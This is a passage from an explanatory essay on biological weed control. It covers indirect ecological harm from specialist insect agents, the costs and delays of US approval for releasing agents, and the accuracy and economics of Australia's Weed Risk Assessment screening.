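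The logistic model used for New Zealand's native weevils shows how this could work. In that model, enemies reduce a population by the fraction *m*/*r*. If each enemy kills at a constant rate *a*, then *P* enemies give *m* = *aP*. As an invented example, suppose *aP*/*r* is normally 0.2, so a native insect settles at 80% of the level it would reach without enemies. If the agent supports enough extra parasitoids to triple *P*, the ratio rises to 0.6 and the native insect falls to 40% of that level. At five times the usual number of enemies, the ratio reaches 1 and the native insect disappears. The agent can remain common throughout if it breeds quickly on an abundant weed. In the short term, though, the agent could draw enemies away from the native insect.

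The main evidence from weed control concerns *Mesoclanis polana*, a seed-feeding fly that Australia released in 1996 against bitou bush, an invasive South African shrub. Carvalheiro, Buckley and Ventim (2008), in *Apparent competition can compromise the safety of highly specific biocontrol agents*, studied 17 food webs linking plants, seed-eating insects and the parasitoids of those insects. Where the fly was more abundant, there were fewer seed-eating insects on native plants and fewer parasitoids, and up to 11 species were missing locally.

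The researchers thought apparent competition was the most likely cause, because the fly shares predators and parasitoids with native seed-eaters. But the evidence is correlational. The fly depends on bitou bush, so it tends to be common where the weed is, and the weed itself could harm native insects by crowding out their food plants. An experiment that removed the fly but left the weed would be more convincing.

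The mechanism has better support. Frost, Peralta and colleagues used shared enemies to predict how plant-eating insects would affect one another (*Apparent competition drives community-wide parasitism rates and changes in host abundance*, 2016). In a field experiment, the predictions helped explain later rates of parasitism and changes in the insects' abundance. This makes the explanation for the Australian losses more plausible, but it doesn't show that the fly caused them.

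### Should an agent have to work?

An effective specialist agent reduces its own food supply, so its numbers should fall along with the weed's. An agent that thrives without reducing the weed can remain a source of food for other animals indefinitely. In a review of such cases, Pearson and Callaway conclude that an agent's effect on its target matters at least as much as its host specificity. Carvalheiro and colleagues also call for more research on effectiveness before release.

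The knapweed programme makes this argument fairly persuasive. It introduced 13 insect species, and in 2008 the plant was still spreading. Each extra species added a risk of side effects, and an agent that achieves nothing has no benefits to offset that risk. Louda and colleagues also recommend choosing agents more selectively.

Predicting which agents will work is harder. Louda and colleagues cite estimates that 20% of weed projects in the United States achieved significant control, while 41% showed some evidence of control. Practitioners want their agents to succeed, so these figures suggest that they often can't tell in advance which ones will. The gall flies might have passed a simple test of effectiveness, because they reduce seed production. Assessors would also have needed a population study of the weed to find out whether losing those seeds would reduce the number of plants.

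Judgments made after release can also be premature. Later research suggests that knapweed may have declined substantially about 30 years after the flies became established, once the store of seed in the soil had run down. If so, the flies' effects on mice and native plants should shrink.

Nobody seems to have checked whether an effectiveness requirement would have excluded the harmful agents without excluding many useful ones. Such a requirement would not have prevented the harm to the flycatcher, because tamarisk beetles would probably have passed easily. Regulators could reasonably require stronger evidence of effectiveness when a weed already has several agents, because another one is then less likely to be worth the risk.

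### Food webs and replacement habitat

Researchers could also map the species likely to eat an agent or share its enemies. Todd, Pearce and Barratt (2021) did this from published records for two agents that attack other insects, in *Using qualitative food webs to predict species at risk of indirect effects*. They suggest using the maps to choose which species to monitor and to find gaps in knowledge. Kotula, Peralta and colleagues have explored using machine learning to predict both direct and indirect effects from ecological networks.

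Landcare Research's *Disentangling food webs with old man’s beard leaf miner* shows what such a map might contain. It describes a fly introduced to New Zealand in 1996 to control an invasive clematis. Seven known parasitoids attack the fly, and two of them also attack a closely related native leaf miner. That makes the native insect worth monitoring, but doesn't show that it is declining. The parasitoids also make the fly less effective against the weed, so mapping them could improve predictions of whether an agent will work.

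The experiment by Frost and colleagues comes closest to testing this approach, but it tested predictions about insect communities, not a forecast made before an agent's release. A map of who eats whom also leaves out quantities. A biologist in 1970 could have guessed that deer mice would eat fly larvae, but would have struggled to predict that their numbers would double.

For tamarisk, the obvious precaution is to establish other nesting trees before the beetles arrive. The plaintiffs in the 2013 lawsuit asked for a plan to replace lost tamarisk with native willows and cottonwoods. *Tamarix Biological Control in North America* (2022), a chapter in a US Forest Service publication, reports nearly universal support for combining the beetles with riverbank restoration. That support doesn't show that restoration preserves flycatcher populations, which would have to be tested by comparing nesting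 success on rivers with and without early planting. Results for the trees themselves are mixed, and *Long-Term Monitoring Following Tamarix spp. Biological Control Suggests Variable Success* follows sites for up to 22 years after beetle releases.

### Do regulators look for these effects?

The laws of the countries compared earlier allow officials to consider indirect harm, but none of their main tests sets a minimum level of effectiveness. New Zealand comes closest, because its officials weigh benefits against harms, which gives applicants good reason to show that an agent will work. In the United States, the Endangered Species Act covers harm to the flycatcher's habitat but doesn't protect a common wildflower whose seeds the mice eat. The draft revision of ISPM 3 would include indirect effects in an importer's paperwork.

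Carvalheiro and colleagues wrote in 2008 that assessing indirect effects was not common practice. Hinz and colleagues counted only direct attack, so an agent that eats only its target counts as harmless in their review. They recommend more systematic monitoring, but mainly to compare the plants an agent uses in the field with its host-range test results, and such surveys would not detect an increase in deer mice.

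The best-documented cases of indirect harm by specialised weed agents involve three fly species, two on knapweed and one on bitou bush. These cases don't show how often such harm occurs, because nobody has examined a representative sample of agents for it. Studying these effects is also slow and expensive. The knapweed research required years of trapping, blood tests and seed experiments, and the paper on the virus appeared more than 30 years after the flies were introduced.

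## What have stricter rules cost?

Evidence of indirect harm gives regulators a reason to require more testing before a release, but many practitioners think they already require too much. Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* (November 2025) reports that the number of agents released worldwide has fallen sharply in recent decades. Some researchers see this decline as a sign of missed opportunities. George Heimpel of the University of Minnesota told the magazine that many people think caution has gone "a little too far".

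Caution has probably also made releases safer. Hinz and her colleagues found in a 2020 paper, cited by Undark, that nearly 20% of the agents released against weeds before 1960 had attacked other plants, compared with about 5% of those released from 2009 to 2016. Researchers have had only a few years to detect attacks by the newest agents, so the 5% may well rise. Practitioners complain that regulators now also reject agents that would have done no harm.

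### A weevil that used safflower only in confinement

Yellow starthistle is a spiny Mediterranean weed that infests about 8 million hectares of the western United States and Canada and can kill horses that eat it. Researchers proposed controlling it with a weevil, *Ceratapion basicorne*, whose larvae feed at the top of the root. But APHIS's *Field Release of Ceratapion basicorne* (2019) reports that the weevil could also develop on safflower, a related oil crop, when confined to that plant.

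In the field, the weevil *C. basicorne* didn't infest safflower. Over three years in eastern Turkey, researchers reared 19 identifiable insects from safflower plants, and none was *C. basicorne*. At two of the sites, the weevil infested 48–98% of the starthistle plants, while the safflower had no insects inside it.

Like other caged insects, the weevil did not have to search for the plant, and in a no-choice test it had nothing else to eat. A false positive arises when a regulator assumes from such a result that the insect will behave the same way in the field.

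In September 2006, the expert group that advises APHIS recommended releasing the weevil. APHIS refused, out of concern that the weevil might harm safflower. Researchers ran two more open-field experiments, making five in all, and the weevil attacked safflower in none of them. APHIS cleared the weevil in September 2019, 13 years after the recommendation (*Notice of Availability of an Environmental Assessment*, 2019). California's agriculture department also concluded, in *Ceratapion basicorne* (2024), that field trials had not supported the concern about safflower.

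Few false positives are as well documented as this one, because research usually stops after a refusal. The field evidence comes from Eurasia, though, and only surveys of American safflower near established weevils could fully settle whether this was a false positive.

*Successes we may not have had* describes the original refusal as closer to a zero-tolerance standard, under which any use of a crop in a cage is enough to reject an agent. Under such a rule, testing more plants raises the chance of rejecting a safe insect. In an invented example, a safe insect has a 2% chance of developing in a cage on any one close relative of the weed, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false positive is 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) if researchers test ten relatives and 45% if they test 30. A longer test list catches more dangerous insects, but it also stops more safe ones unless somebody weighs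 the results instead of treating any positive as grounds for rejection.

### Would past successes pass today?

*Successes we may not have had*, a 2014 paper by Hinz, Schwarzländer and two colleagues, examines what such a standard could rule out. It compares test results with field records for five past US introductions and concludes that APHIS would probably approve none of them if researchers applied today.

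| Agent and target | US release | Plants that would probably block approval | Field record by 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf beetle, St John's wort | 1945 | A garden relative of the weed | Some severe defoliation, which became rarer |
| Gall mite, field bindweed | 1989 | Native bindweeds, two of them federally listed | Mite not reported where they grow |
| Two leaf beetles, purple loosestrife | 1992 | Crepe myrtle, an ornamental | Brief damage near loosestrife |
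| Stem weevil, Dalmatian toadflax | 1996 | A native relative listed as endangered in Ohio | No attack reported |
| Leaf beetle, tropical soda apple | 2003 | Eggplant | No attack reported |

The benefits were large in some cases. St John's wort had infested more than 800,000 hectares of California, and the beetle helped reduce the infestation to less than 1% of that area. A preliminary analysis put the savings from the soda apple beetle at $3–8 million a year in Florida.

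The conclusion that all five would fail doesn't show how often the rules stop good agents, because the paper deliberately chose agents that had worked, that it considered environmentally safe, and that it expected APHIS to refuse. For two of the five, the bindweed mite and the toadflax weevil, the paper would also have waited for better tests before a decision.

Their forecast of what APHIS would do relied on the reason APHIS gave for refusing the starthistle weevil. APHIS has since reversed that decision, which makes the forecast less convincing, especially for the soda apple beetle, whose case is very similar. A few of the beetle's larvae grew up on eggplant in confinement, but researchers found no beetles in 30 unsprayed eggplant fields in South America, and the beetles ignored eggplant in an open-field test.

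The advisory group's decision not to recommend releasing a related beetle, *Gratiana graminea*, is better evidence of excessive caution. In tests, females laid an average of 86 eggs on tropical soda apple and 0.1 on eggplant, and no larvae developed on eggplant. By those figures, the species was safer than the beetle already in Florida.

The paper recommends that regulators give more weight to choice tests and open-field tests, and weigh benefits against risks as New Zealand does. Neither change would fully solve the problem. New Zealand judged the broom seed beetle safe for tagasaste based on choice tests, but the beetle attacked it anyway. A 2011 review concluded that New Zealand's current rules would have kept out its St John's wort beetles, one of the country's greatest successes in biological control.

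### How long approval takes

Testing and permitting take three to 15 years and cost $1–2 million per agent, according to Undark. Tichenor (2017), in *Why has it taken so long to Permit new Weed Biocontrol Agents?*, gives a breakdown from inside APHIS. Researchers spend three to seven years finding and testing an agent. The official review then takes two to four years, and the steps in his timeline add up to 50 months.

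| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Advisory group's review and recommendation | 7 |
| APHIS's decision whether to proceed | 1 |
| Endangered-species review | 24 |
| Environmental assessment and consultation with tribes | 12 |
| Public comment | 1 |
| Replies and environmental finding | 4 |
| Permit | 1 |

Tichenor also listed 15 petitions filed from 2012 to 2016. By April 2017, three had led to permits and 12 were still in progress, including five of the seven from 2012. In March 2018, APHIS announced that it had cleared one of those five, a weevil for controlling yellow toadflax, about six years after the petition (APHIS 2018). APHIS later cleared a garlic mustard weevil that had been near the start of the process in 2017.

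The list contains no refusals, but its numbering skips three petitions, so it may omit some that researchers withdrew or officials rejected, and it can't be used to calculate a refusal rate. There are also few new cases. WSSA (2021), a report from the Weed Science Society of America, counted two petitions to the advisory group in 2020, and APHIS's *Stakeholder Consultation for Proposed Environmental Release of Novel Biological Control Agents* had one open for comment in July 2026. This could be because the rules deter applicants or because few people have money to develop agents.

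Testing costs little compared with what a successful agent can save. *Biological control*, from the University of California's pest management programme (UC IPM), cites benefit-to-cost ratios from 8:1 to 7,405:1 for projects around the world. Economists probably study successful projects more often than failures, so a new applicant shouldn't expect such returns. UC IPM also cites a review that found effective control of 61% of the weeds targeted in North America, while APHIS gives a worldwide success rate of 33% for weed programmes.

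### What a year of starthistle costs

APHIS's assessment of the starthistle weevil includes an unusually full account of the cost of inaction. It cites a 2003 estimate by University of California economists that starthistle had infested 12 million of the 40 million acres in California where it could grow. An infestation lowered the value of good rangeland by $50 an acre, so protecting the remaining 28 million acres would be worth up to $1.4 billion. A separate study valued the water the weed uses in the Sacramento River watershed at $16–75 million a year.

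To get $1.4 billion, the economists assumed that all the threatened land is good rangeland and that control is complete. They also assumed that the weed spreads by 10% a year and would fill the 40 million acres within a decade. But APHIS cites a survey in which the infested area grew by 81% from 1985 to 2002, or about 3.6% a year. At that rate, the weed would take about 35 years to fill the same land.

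The cost of delay depends heavily on how well the weevil works. As a rough estimate, if the weed spreads at 3.6% a year, it takes over about 430,000 acres in the first year, which costs landowners $21 million if all of it is good rangeland. If the weevil has a one-in-three chance of halving the spread, each year's delay costs about $3.5 million, more than the total cost of testing and permitting. If it has the same chance of slowing the spread by only a tenth, each year's delay costs $0.7 million. The lower figure may be closer to the truth, because the weevil stunts the plant without killing it, and six other introduced insects already attack the flower heads.

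Meanwhile, landowners keep spraying starthistle with herbicides. Clopyralid, the one Californians use most against it, can damage or kill most plants in the sunflower family, including the native thistles. The weevil, by contrast, ate less than 0.1% of those thistles' leaf surface in no-choice tests. APHIS also reports that some starthistle resists herbicides, with the first resistant plants found in Washington state in 1989.

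Native species can also lose habitat when a weed is left uncontrolled. In 1999, flea beetles released against leafy spurge had fed on 87% of the native spurge plants growing among the weed. By 2002, the weed's cover had fallen from over 50% to under 6%, and the native population had grown from 31 plants to 542. A regulator who saw only the 1999 figures would probably have regretted the release. The study had no beetle-free site for comparison, but the release at least doesn't seem to have harmed the native population.

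APHIS could reverse its refusal of the starthistle weevil, but it could not have reversed an approval. That is a good reason to wait when more research could settle the question, but a weaker one once the field results agree, because the weed's spread is also hard to undo. *Successes we may not have had* argues that land seldom returns to its former state after an invasive plant takes it over.

### Why one assessment seldom weighs both

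The starthistle figures are included because an American environmental assessment has to discuss what happens if APHIS issues no permit, but they have little influence on the decision. According to *Successes we may not have had*, APHIS has no mandate to weigh an agent's risks against its benefits, and a potential risk to a crop or a listed species usually stops the release. Tichenor describes the standard for listed species as no harm, even to a single plant.

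The two sides are also hard to compare, because an agent may save ranchers money but put a native insect at risk, and the insect has no market price. The comparison is easier when both sides involve native species. Hawaii's wiliwili tree was in such danger from an invasive gall wasp that conservationists were storing its seeds, until researchers released a parasitic wasp in 2008 to control the pest. An assessor could compare the likely loss of the tree with the possible loss of native insects. *A benefit–risk analysis for biological control introductions* (2024) proposes a general framework that measures both benefits and risks by their effects on native biodiversity.

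Agencies may also refuse releases to avoid blame. If a released beetle destroys a crop, people can easily find out which agency approved it, but few will blame an agency that refused a weevil when starthistle spreads to another valley.

### The case for staying strict

The past successes look safe partly because people judged them by weaker standards. The main evidence that the St John's wort beetle did not harm one native relative of the weed is a 1985 report that the native plant was still common, although an experiment had shown that the beetle's larvae could make it smaller. The bindweed mite has a clean record largely because California refused to allow it, and nearly all the native bindweeds at risk grow only there.

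The paper also left out the thistle weevil *R. conicus*, which had done harm and so didn't fit the selection criteria. That was reasonable for the paper's purpose, but a rule that would have stopped five useful agents may still be worth having if it would also have stopped *R. conicus*. Someone would have to apply the rule to every past agent, harmful and harmless, to find out whether it is.

Another objection is that errors often harm species that nobody speaks for. Public comment does little to correct this. APHIS's draft assessment for releasing the starthistle weevil across the continental United States drew one comment, which opposed biological control in general. But the plant that delayed the weevil's approval was safflower, a crop. Farmers notice damage to safflower and can spray for it, while a native thistle may decline for years before anyone counts it. Regulators could therefore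 accept a little more risk to crops without lowering the protection for wild plants, which would address a fair part of the practitioners' complaint.

Kayri Havens of the Chicago Botanic Garden also warned in Undark that a starving insect may evolve to eat a slightly different plant. Hinz and Heimpel replied that a shift to something entirely new is very unlikely, but they accept that a specialist may gradually move to very close relatives of its usual host, which are the plants that strict testing is meant to protect.

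Some of the delay may have little to do with strict tests. Warner and Maurano (2007), in *The decline of biological control in California and Hawaii*, found that release permits had fallen steeply in both states over four decades, and blamed the fall in California mainly on institutional decline. In Tichenor's timeline, endangered species take up nearly half of the official review time. More reviewers might speed this up, but the strict standard creates much of the work, because APHIS considers every listed species in the 48 contiguous states.

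More staff would probably not have sped up the starthistle weevil's approval much. The Fish and Wildlife Service had agreed by May 2008 that the weevil was unlikely to harm listed thistles, but approval took another 11 years. The petitioners had no guidelines on how much field evidence about safflower would be enough.

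## How well does weed risk assessment pick out future weeds?

Since 1997, Australian officials have used a questionnaire, the Weed Risk Assessment (WRA), to score new plants proposed for import, and they reject any plant that scores above six. Applicants know this pass mark in advance, unlike the researchers who petitioned to release the starthistle weevil.

In tests, the WRA has flagged about nine in ten of the plants that became major invaders. But most of the plants it rejects would probably have done no harm, because few imported plants become weeds. The WRA may still be worth using, since one bad weed can cost more than many harmless garden plants are worth.

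Australia screens deliberate imports because they have caused much of its weed problem. *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment* (Smith 1999), a thesis that tested the new system, reports that only 18% of the country's major weeds arrived by accident, while 31% were imported as ornamentals. Pasture plants have a particularly bad record. Of 463 grasses and legumes that agronomists brought to northern Australia, 13% became weeds, and less than 1% were useful without also causing weed problems.

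### From 49 answers to one score

Officials first check the plant's identity and look for it on the lists of permitted and prohibited species. If it is new to the country, an assessor works through 49 questions in eight groups.

| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication | 3 | Is the species highly domesticated? |
| Climate and distribution | 5 | Does it suit Australian climates? |
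| Weed elsewhere | 5 | Is it a weed of farms in other countries? |
| Undesirable traits | 12 | Does it form dense thickets? |
| Plant type | 4 | Is it a grass? |
| Reproduction | 7 | Does it regrow from fragments? |
| Dispersal | 8 | Do birds spread its seeds? |
| Persistence | 5 | Do its seeds last more than a year in the soil? |

Most answers are yes, no or don't know. A "yes" to a weedy trait usually adds to the score, and a "no" adds nothing or takes a point off. Each answer is worth between −3 and 5 points, and the total can run from −26 to 60. A plant is accepted if it scores less than 1, rejected if it scores more than 6, and evaluated further if it scores from 1 to 6. The assessor can skip questions but must answer at least ten, spread across the questionnaire.

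The scoring leans towards caution. If nobody knows how well a plant suits the Australian climate, it gets the maximum of two points on each of two climate questions. It gets another point if people are likely to spread it on purpose, as they are with almost any plant imported for sale, and one more if it produces viable seed. That makes six points, and one more would mean rejection. Smith concludes that the burden of proof is on the importer, who has to show how the plant differs from a weed.

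Japanese knotweed shows how the points add up. Speek, Davies and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment with different estimates for invasiveness*, scored 111 foreign plants that grow wild in the Netherlands. They adapted three questions to Dutch conditions and answered the climate and history questions as if the plants had not yet arrived. Knotweed scored 24. The two climate questions would give it four points because it comes from temperate East Asia, and it would get a fifth because gardeners planted it on purpose. The other 19 come from its record as a notorious weed in other countries and from its biology, including its dense thickets and its ability to regrow from small fragments. Snowdrop, a garden bulb that few people consider a pest, scored 15, so it would have failed too.

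The WRA score doesn't measure damage, so knotweed's 24 doesn't mean it would do twice the harm of a plant that scores 12. Risk specialists usually assess risk in four steps: they identify the hazard, work out how harm increases with its amount, estimate where and how much of it there will be, and combine the results. Smith points out that the WRA covers only the first.

### The test on 370 plants

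Paul Pheloung, who developed the system, tested it on 370 plants that were already in Australia. Weed specialists scored each plant as if it had never arrived, and a panel of 12 scientists rated the plants they knew. The panel rated 139 as serious weeds, 147 as minor weeds and 84 as not weeds.

The WRA accepted none of the serious weeds, though it sent some of them for further evaluation instead of rejecting them. It accepted 16% of the minor weeds and rejected 7% of the non-weeds. Overall, 29% of the plants needed further evaluation.

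These results look better than they should, because Pheloung chose the cut-offs after seeing the scores. He set the lower cut-off so that the WRA would accept no serious weeds, and the upper one so that it would reject fewer than 10% of non-weeds. With the upper cut-off one point lower, only 22% of plants would have needed further evaluation, but the WRA would have rejected 15% of the non-weeds. As with Paynter's threshold for host-range scores, a fair test needs species that weren't used to set the cut-offs.

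About four fifths of the test plants were weeds of some kind, a far higher share than among real imports, which left only 84 harmless plants to test. The 7% is about six of those 84, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 15%.

Smith checked how much the results depended on the panel's opinions by reclassifying the same plants using published weed lists. The two classifications often differed. The panel had rated half of the 134 plants that were on none of the lists as weeds. When plants were classified by the lists instead of the panel's ratings, the share of non-weeds that the WRA accepted outright fell from 54% to 40%, and the share of weeds it rejected outright rose from 70% to 75%.

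The results also varied between plant families. The WRA accepted none of the harmless grasses or harmless members of the daisy family, though the sample included very few of either. Among legumes, it rejected only 40% of the weeds and accepted only 28% of the non-weeds. This weakness matters because pasture plant breeders want to import legumes.

### Tests in other countries

Researchers have since tested the system in places that weren't used to set the cut-offs, including Hawaii, the Czech Republic, Japan's Bonin Islands and Florida, which gives much better evidence than the original test. *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, 2008) reports that across these tests the system rejected 90% of major invaders and accepted 70% of non-invaders on average.

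The WRA accepted 70% of the non-invaders but didn't reject all the rest, because many needed further evaluation. Researchers working in Hawaii had added a secondary screen for such plants. This short decision tree reuses a few of the answers, such as whether a tree tolerates shade and whether birds or wind carry its seeds, and moves most of the undecided plants to "accept" or "reject". According to Gordon, it cut the share that needed further evaluation from 27% to 10%.

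The Florida test used the secondary screen on 158 species. Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Invasive Plants in Florida Using the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, found that the assessment rejected 92% of the invaders. It accepted 73% of the non-invaders, rejected 8% and left 19% undecided. It was equally accurate for weeds of farms and of natural areas, which is encouraging because Smith had found the WRA insensitive to weeds of natural areas in Australia.

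The Dutch results were less encouraging. Of the 111 plants, 110 scored above 6 and one, a willow, needed further evaluation. Only 19 were on lists of the worst invaders in neighbouring regions. But the sample contained only plants that had already gone wild, so the results don't show how the WRA scores plants that stay in gardens.

The Dutch scores helped to pick out the listed plants. If we pick one listed and one unlisted plant at random, the listed one has the higher score about 86% of the time. The score was much worse at picking out the plants that were spreading fastest (54%) or that most often dominated the ground where they grew (59%), and neither result was clearly better than chance. Speek and colleagues conclude that the WRA is better at predicting how noxious a plant is than how far it spreads. Pineapple weed, for example, is one of the most widespread foreign plants in the Netherlands,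 but people don't regard it as harmful.

Even the 86% may be partly circular. The researchers answered the questions using fact sheets from two European databases of invasive species, and they took some of their lists of the worst invaders from the same databases. A plant with a bad reputation would therefore tend both to score high and to be on a list.

The best cut-off for the Dutch plants was 18. Studies in Japan and Canada had also settled on higher cut-offs than Australia's, at 10 and 14 respectively. This may be because people know more about weeds now than they did in the 1990s. There are more fact sheets on weeds, and they tend to describe a plant at its worst, so an assessor can find more reasons to answer "yes". If so, a fixed cut-off becomes stricter over time.

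### Why most rejections may be wrong

In the thesis, Smith worked out what the base rate means for the WRA's rejections, and published the argument the same year with ecologists Mark Lonsdale and Jim Fortune.

The biologist Mark Williamson's rule of thumb is that about 10% of imported species get into the wild, 10% of those establish there, and 10% of those become pests, or one in 1,000 overall. Another estimate, for Australia, is 0.23%. Smith estimated a higher rate for deliberate imports, 2% to 5.6%, because people help them to establish. This range assumes that 20% of imported plants go wild and 10% to 28% of those become weeds.

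Suppose importers propose 1,000 plants, of which 20 would become weeds. A screen that rejects 90% of weeds and 7% of harmless plants would stop 18 of the 20 weeds and 69 of the 980 harmless plants. So only 18 of the 87 rejected plants, about one in five, would be weeds. The 90% comes from the later tests and the 7% from Pheloung's, but using the Florida figures for both rates gives almost the same share (19%).

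Smith's own example gave a less favorable result. With 85% accuracy for both weeds and non-weeds, the assessment would stop 17 weeds and 147 harmless plants, so only about one in ten of the stopped plants would be a weed. But this counts plants sent for further evaluation as stopped, although officials may later let some of them in.

More generally, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of weeds that the screen rejects and *f* the share of harmless plants that it rejects, then:

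share of rejections that are right = *sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table keeps *s* at 90% and *f* at 7% and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Rejections that are right | Weeds among plants not rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23% (all imports, one estimate) | 3% | 0.02% |
| 2% (Smith's lower figure) | 21% | 0.2% |
| 5.6% (Smith's upper figure) | 43% | 0.6% |
| 13% (northern pasture plants) | 66% | 1.6% |

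The same questionnaire could therefore be right about two thirds of the pasture plants it rejects but wrong about most of the ornamentals it rejects. The last column is more reassuring, because whatever the base rate, plants that pass the screen are much less likely to become weeds than unscreened plants.

### Can it still pay?

Letting in a weed and rejecting a harmless plant do different amounts of harm. In the example with 20 future weeds, rejecting the 87 flagged plants keeps out 18 weeds and 69 harmless plants. That is worthwhile if a weed does more than 3.8 times as much harm as a harmless plant does good (69 ÷ 18). The other 913 plants include two weeds and 911 harmless plants, so letting them in makes sense unless a weed does more than about 456 times as much harm as a harmless plant does good. Officials should follow the screen if the ratio of harm to good is between these two values,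 let every plant in if it is lower, and ban all new plants if it is higher.

Those limits are easy to meet. Smith cites a weed control cost to Australian agriculture of over A$3.3 billion a year and about 1,100 foreign plants on weed lists, or roughly A$3 million a year per weed. At a ratio of 3.8, a harmless plant would have to be worth about A$800,000 a year to justify letting in the flagged group. Few new garden plants are likely to be worth that much, especially since a gardener who can't buy one will usually buy another. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of screening, because a new weed may take decades to become that expensive, but the A$3.3 billion also leaves out damage to native plants.

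Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2006) give the fullest economic reply to the base-rate argument in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*. They accepted that a screen excludes many harmless plants for each weed it stops, and counted the lost trade as a cost, but still found that the Australian programme produces a net benefit. They put the system's accuracy at nearly 90%, according to the news article *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* (2006). The article also reports that they used low estimates of the damage invasive species do and high estimates of what ornamental plants are worth, both of which made a net benefit harder to show.

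The financial result depends on the period counted, because importers lose sales immediately while a weed's damage builds up over many years. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator*, a 2020 paper on a related Australian tool, cites an estimate that the WRA became profitable within a decade and will save up to A$1.8 billion over 50 years. EPPO's *The Australian Weed Risk Assessment System* (2008) gives the saving as A$1.8 million, which is probably a misprint.

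Screening may pay off even more for animals. Keller and colleagues expected this, according to O'Donnell's *More aggressive import screening is cost-effective, says study*. A later study estimated the benefit for reptiles and amphibians entering the United States at about $54,000 to $141,000 per species, assuming that those that establish do moderate damage, according to UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows*. Lodge, Simonin and colleagues (2016) conclude more broadly in *Risk analysis and bioeconomics of invasive species* that prevention has the greatest long-term net benefit of any policy. Three of that review's authors also worked on the 2006 study, so it isn't fully independent.

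The economic case for weed risk assessment holds even if most of the plants it rejects would not have become weeds. A more serious concern is that the accuracy figure may be unreliable, because it comes from tests on plants that people already knew had or had not become weeds.

### How far to trust the tests

Lonsdale, who also supervised Smith's thesis, has taken those doubts furthest. In *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, Lonsdale (2010) asks why studies of the WRA report impressive accuracy when many ecologists think invasions are nearly impossible to predict, because they depend on chance and the new environment as well as on the plant. The base rate explains part of the discrepancy. Lonsdale suspects that careless testing explains some of the rest, and compares those studies with the standards that medical researchers apply to diagnostic tests.

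In medicine, the person who reads a test result shouldn't know whether the patient has the disease, but weed specialists who score a notorious weed already know that it is one. Smith found that four of the five people who scored the plants in Pheloung's test had also helped to rate them as weeds or non-weeds. An assessor who dislikes a plant could easily answer the doubtful questions against it and also rate it as a weed.

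Opinions about weeds also depend on how useful people find the plant. When researchers tried the WRA in New Zealand, experts disagreed widely about how weedy the plants were. Williams, an ecologist at Landcare Research, attributes this largely to how useful the experts thought each plant was. The WRA's score ignores usefulness, which Williams considers a major benefit, but the tests still compare that score with ratings that are affected by usefulness.

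Another objection is that researchers drop species when they can't find enough information to score them. The dropped species may differ from the scored ones, just as patients who leave a medical trial may differ from those who stay. Plants new to trade are likely to be poorly studied, so the tests may leave out the kind of plant that importers are most likely to propose.

Even for well-studied plants, the information may come from the wrong place. A researcher who looks up the seed production of an established weed may find a figure from a country it has invaded, while someone assessing a new plant has only figures from its native range. These figures can differ because invasive plants often grow more vigorously abroad, where they have escaped their usual pests and diseases.

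Lonsdale notes that some species take hundreds of years to become invasive, so a plant counted as a non-weed in a test may be a weed that hasn't spread yet. Air potato, for example, might well have passed as harmless in a Florida test in 1930. Some of the WRA's apparent false positives may therefore turn out to be correct, and some plants it seemed right to accept may turn out to be false negatives.

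In Lonsdale's view, a better test would start with a large group of incoming foreign species. One set of people would establish which became weeds, and different people would score a random sample of weeds and non-weeds, using a system built from other species. Australian botanic gardens have met part of this standard with their own scoring system. *Australia's Botanic Gardens weed risk assessment procedure* (2008) reports that three gardens scored 100 plants, while a national survey and a literature review separately established how weedy the plants were. The system was about 80% accurate for low-risk and high-risk plants, and less accurate for those in between. But the developers chose the cut-offs using the same 100 plants.

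It is hard to say how much these flaws matter for the WRA. Onderdonk, Gordon and colleagues (2010), in *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system*, found that the tests differed in the share of weeds among their plants and in how much evidence they required for an answer. When they varied such choices in the Florida data, overall accuracy changed relatively little, which suggests the results don't depend on one team's methods. But nearly all the tests used plants with known histories, and repeating them in more countries doesn't remove that shared flaw.

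### What happened after 1997

According to EPPO, Australia assessed 1,000 proposals to import plants between 1997 and 2003. It refused 30% of them, allowed 46%, and looked more closely at the remaining 24%.

Australia refused far more plants than the test results would suggest. In the worked example, the screen rejected 87 of 1,000 plants, but Australia refused about 300 per 1,000. If only 20 of the 1,000 would have become weeds, at least 280 of the refusals were mistakes. If 56 would have, which is Smith's upper figure, at least 244 were mistakes. A screen that rejects 90% of weeds and 7% of harmless plants would refuse 30% of all proposals only if about 28% of them were future weeds.

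So either importers propose much weedier plants than Smith assumed, or the WRA rejects many more harmless plants in practice than it did in the tests, or both. The assessments include plants from Australia's genetic resource centres, which hold material for breeding crops and pastures, and these plants may well be weedier than ornamentals. Missing information, particularly on climate, could also have raised some scores.

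A trial in the United States gave a very different result. Gordon scored 100 plants that had entered the country since 1995, using information from outside the continental United States. The WRA would have accepted over 70% of them, required further evaluation for 20% and rejected fewer than 10%. Gordon had expected more rejections, based on Australian experience. If the WRA made errors at the Florida rates, a rejection rate below 10% would mean that fewer than about 2.4% of the plants were future weeds, which is close to Smith's lower figure. But 100 plants is a small sample, and the outcome for most of them is still unknown.

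The higher refusal rate in Australia weakens the economic case. Refusing 280 harmless plants to keep out 20 weeds is worthwhile only if a weed costs more than 14 times what a harmless plant is worth, instead of about four times. If a weed costs roughly A$3 million a year, the refusals are still worthwhile as long as the average harmless plant is worth less than about A$210,000 a year.

*An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation* (Weber, Panetta and colleagues, 2009) examined which answers had influenced the recommendations. Grasses and members of the saltbush family were among the most likely to be rejected, and palms were among the most likely to be accepted. A model with only five of the questions gave the same outcome as the full WRA for 71% of species. The five were whether people spread the plant by accident, whether it has a weedy relative in its genus, whether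 it is a weed elsewhere, whether it tolerates damage, cultivation or fire, and whether it reproduces vegetatively.

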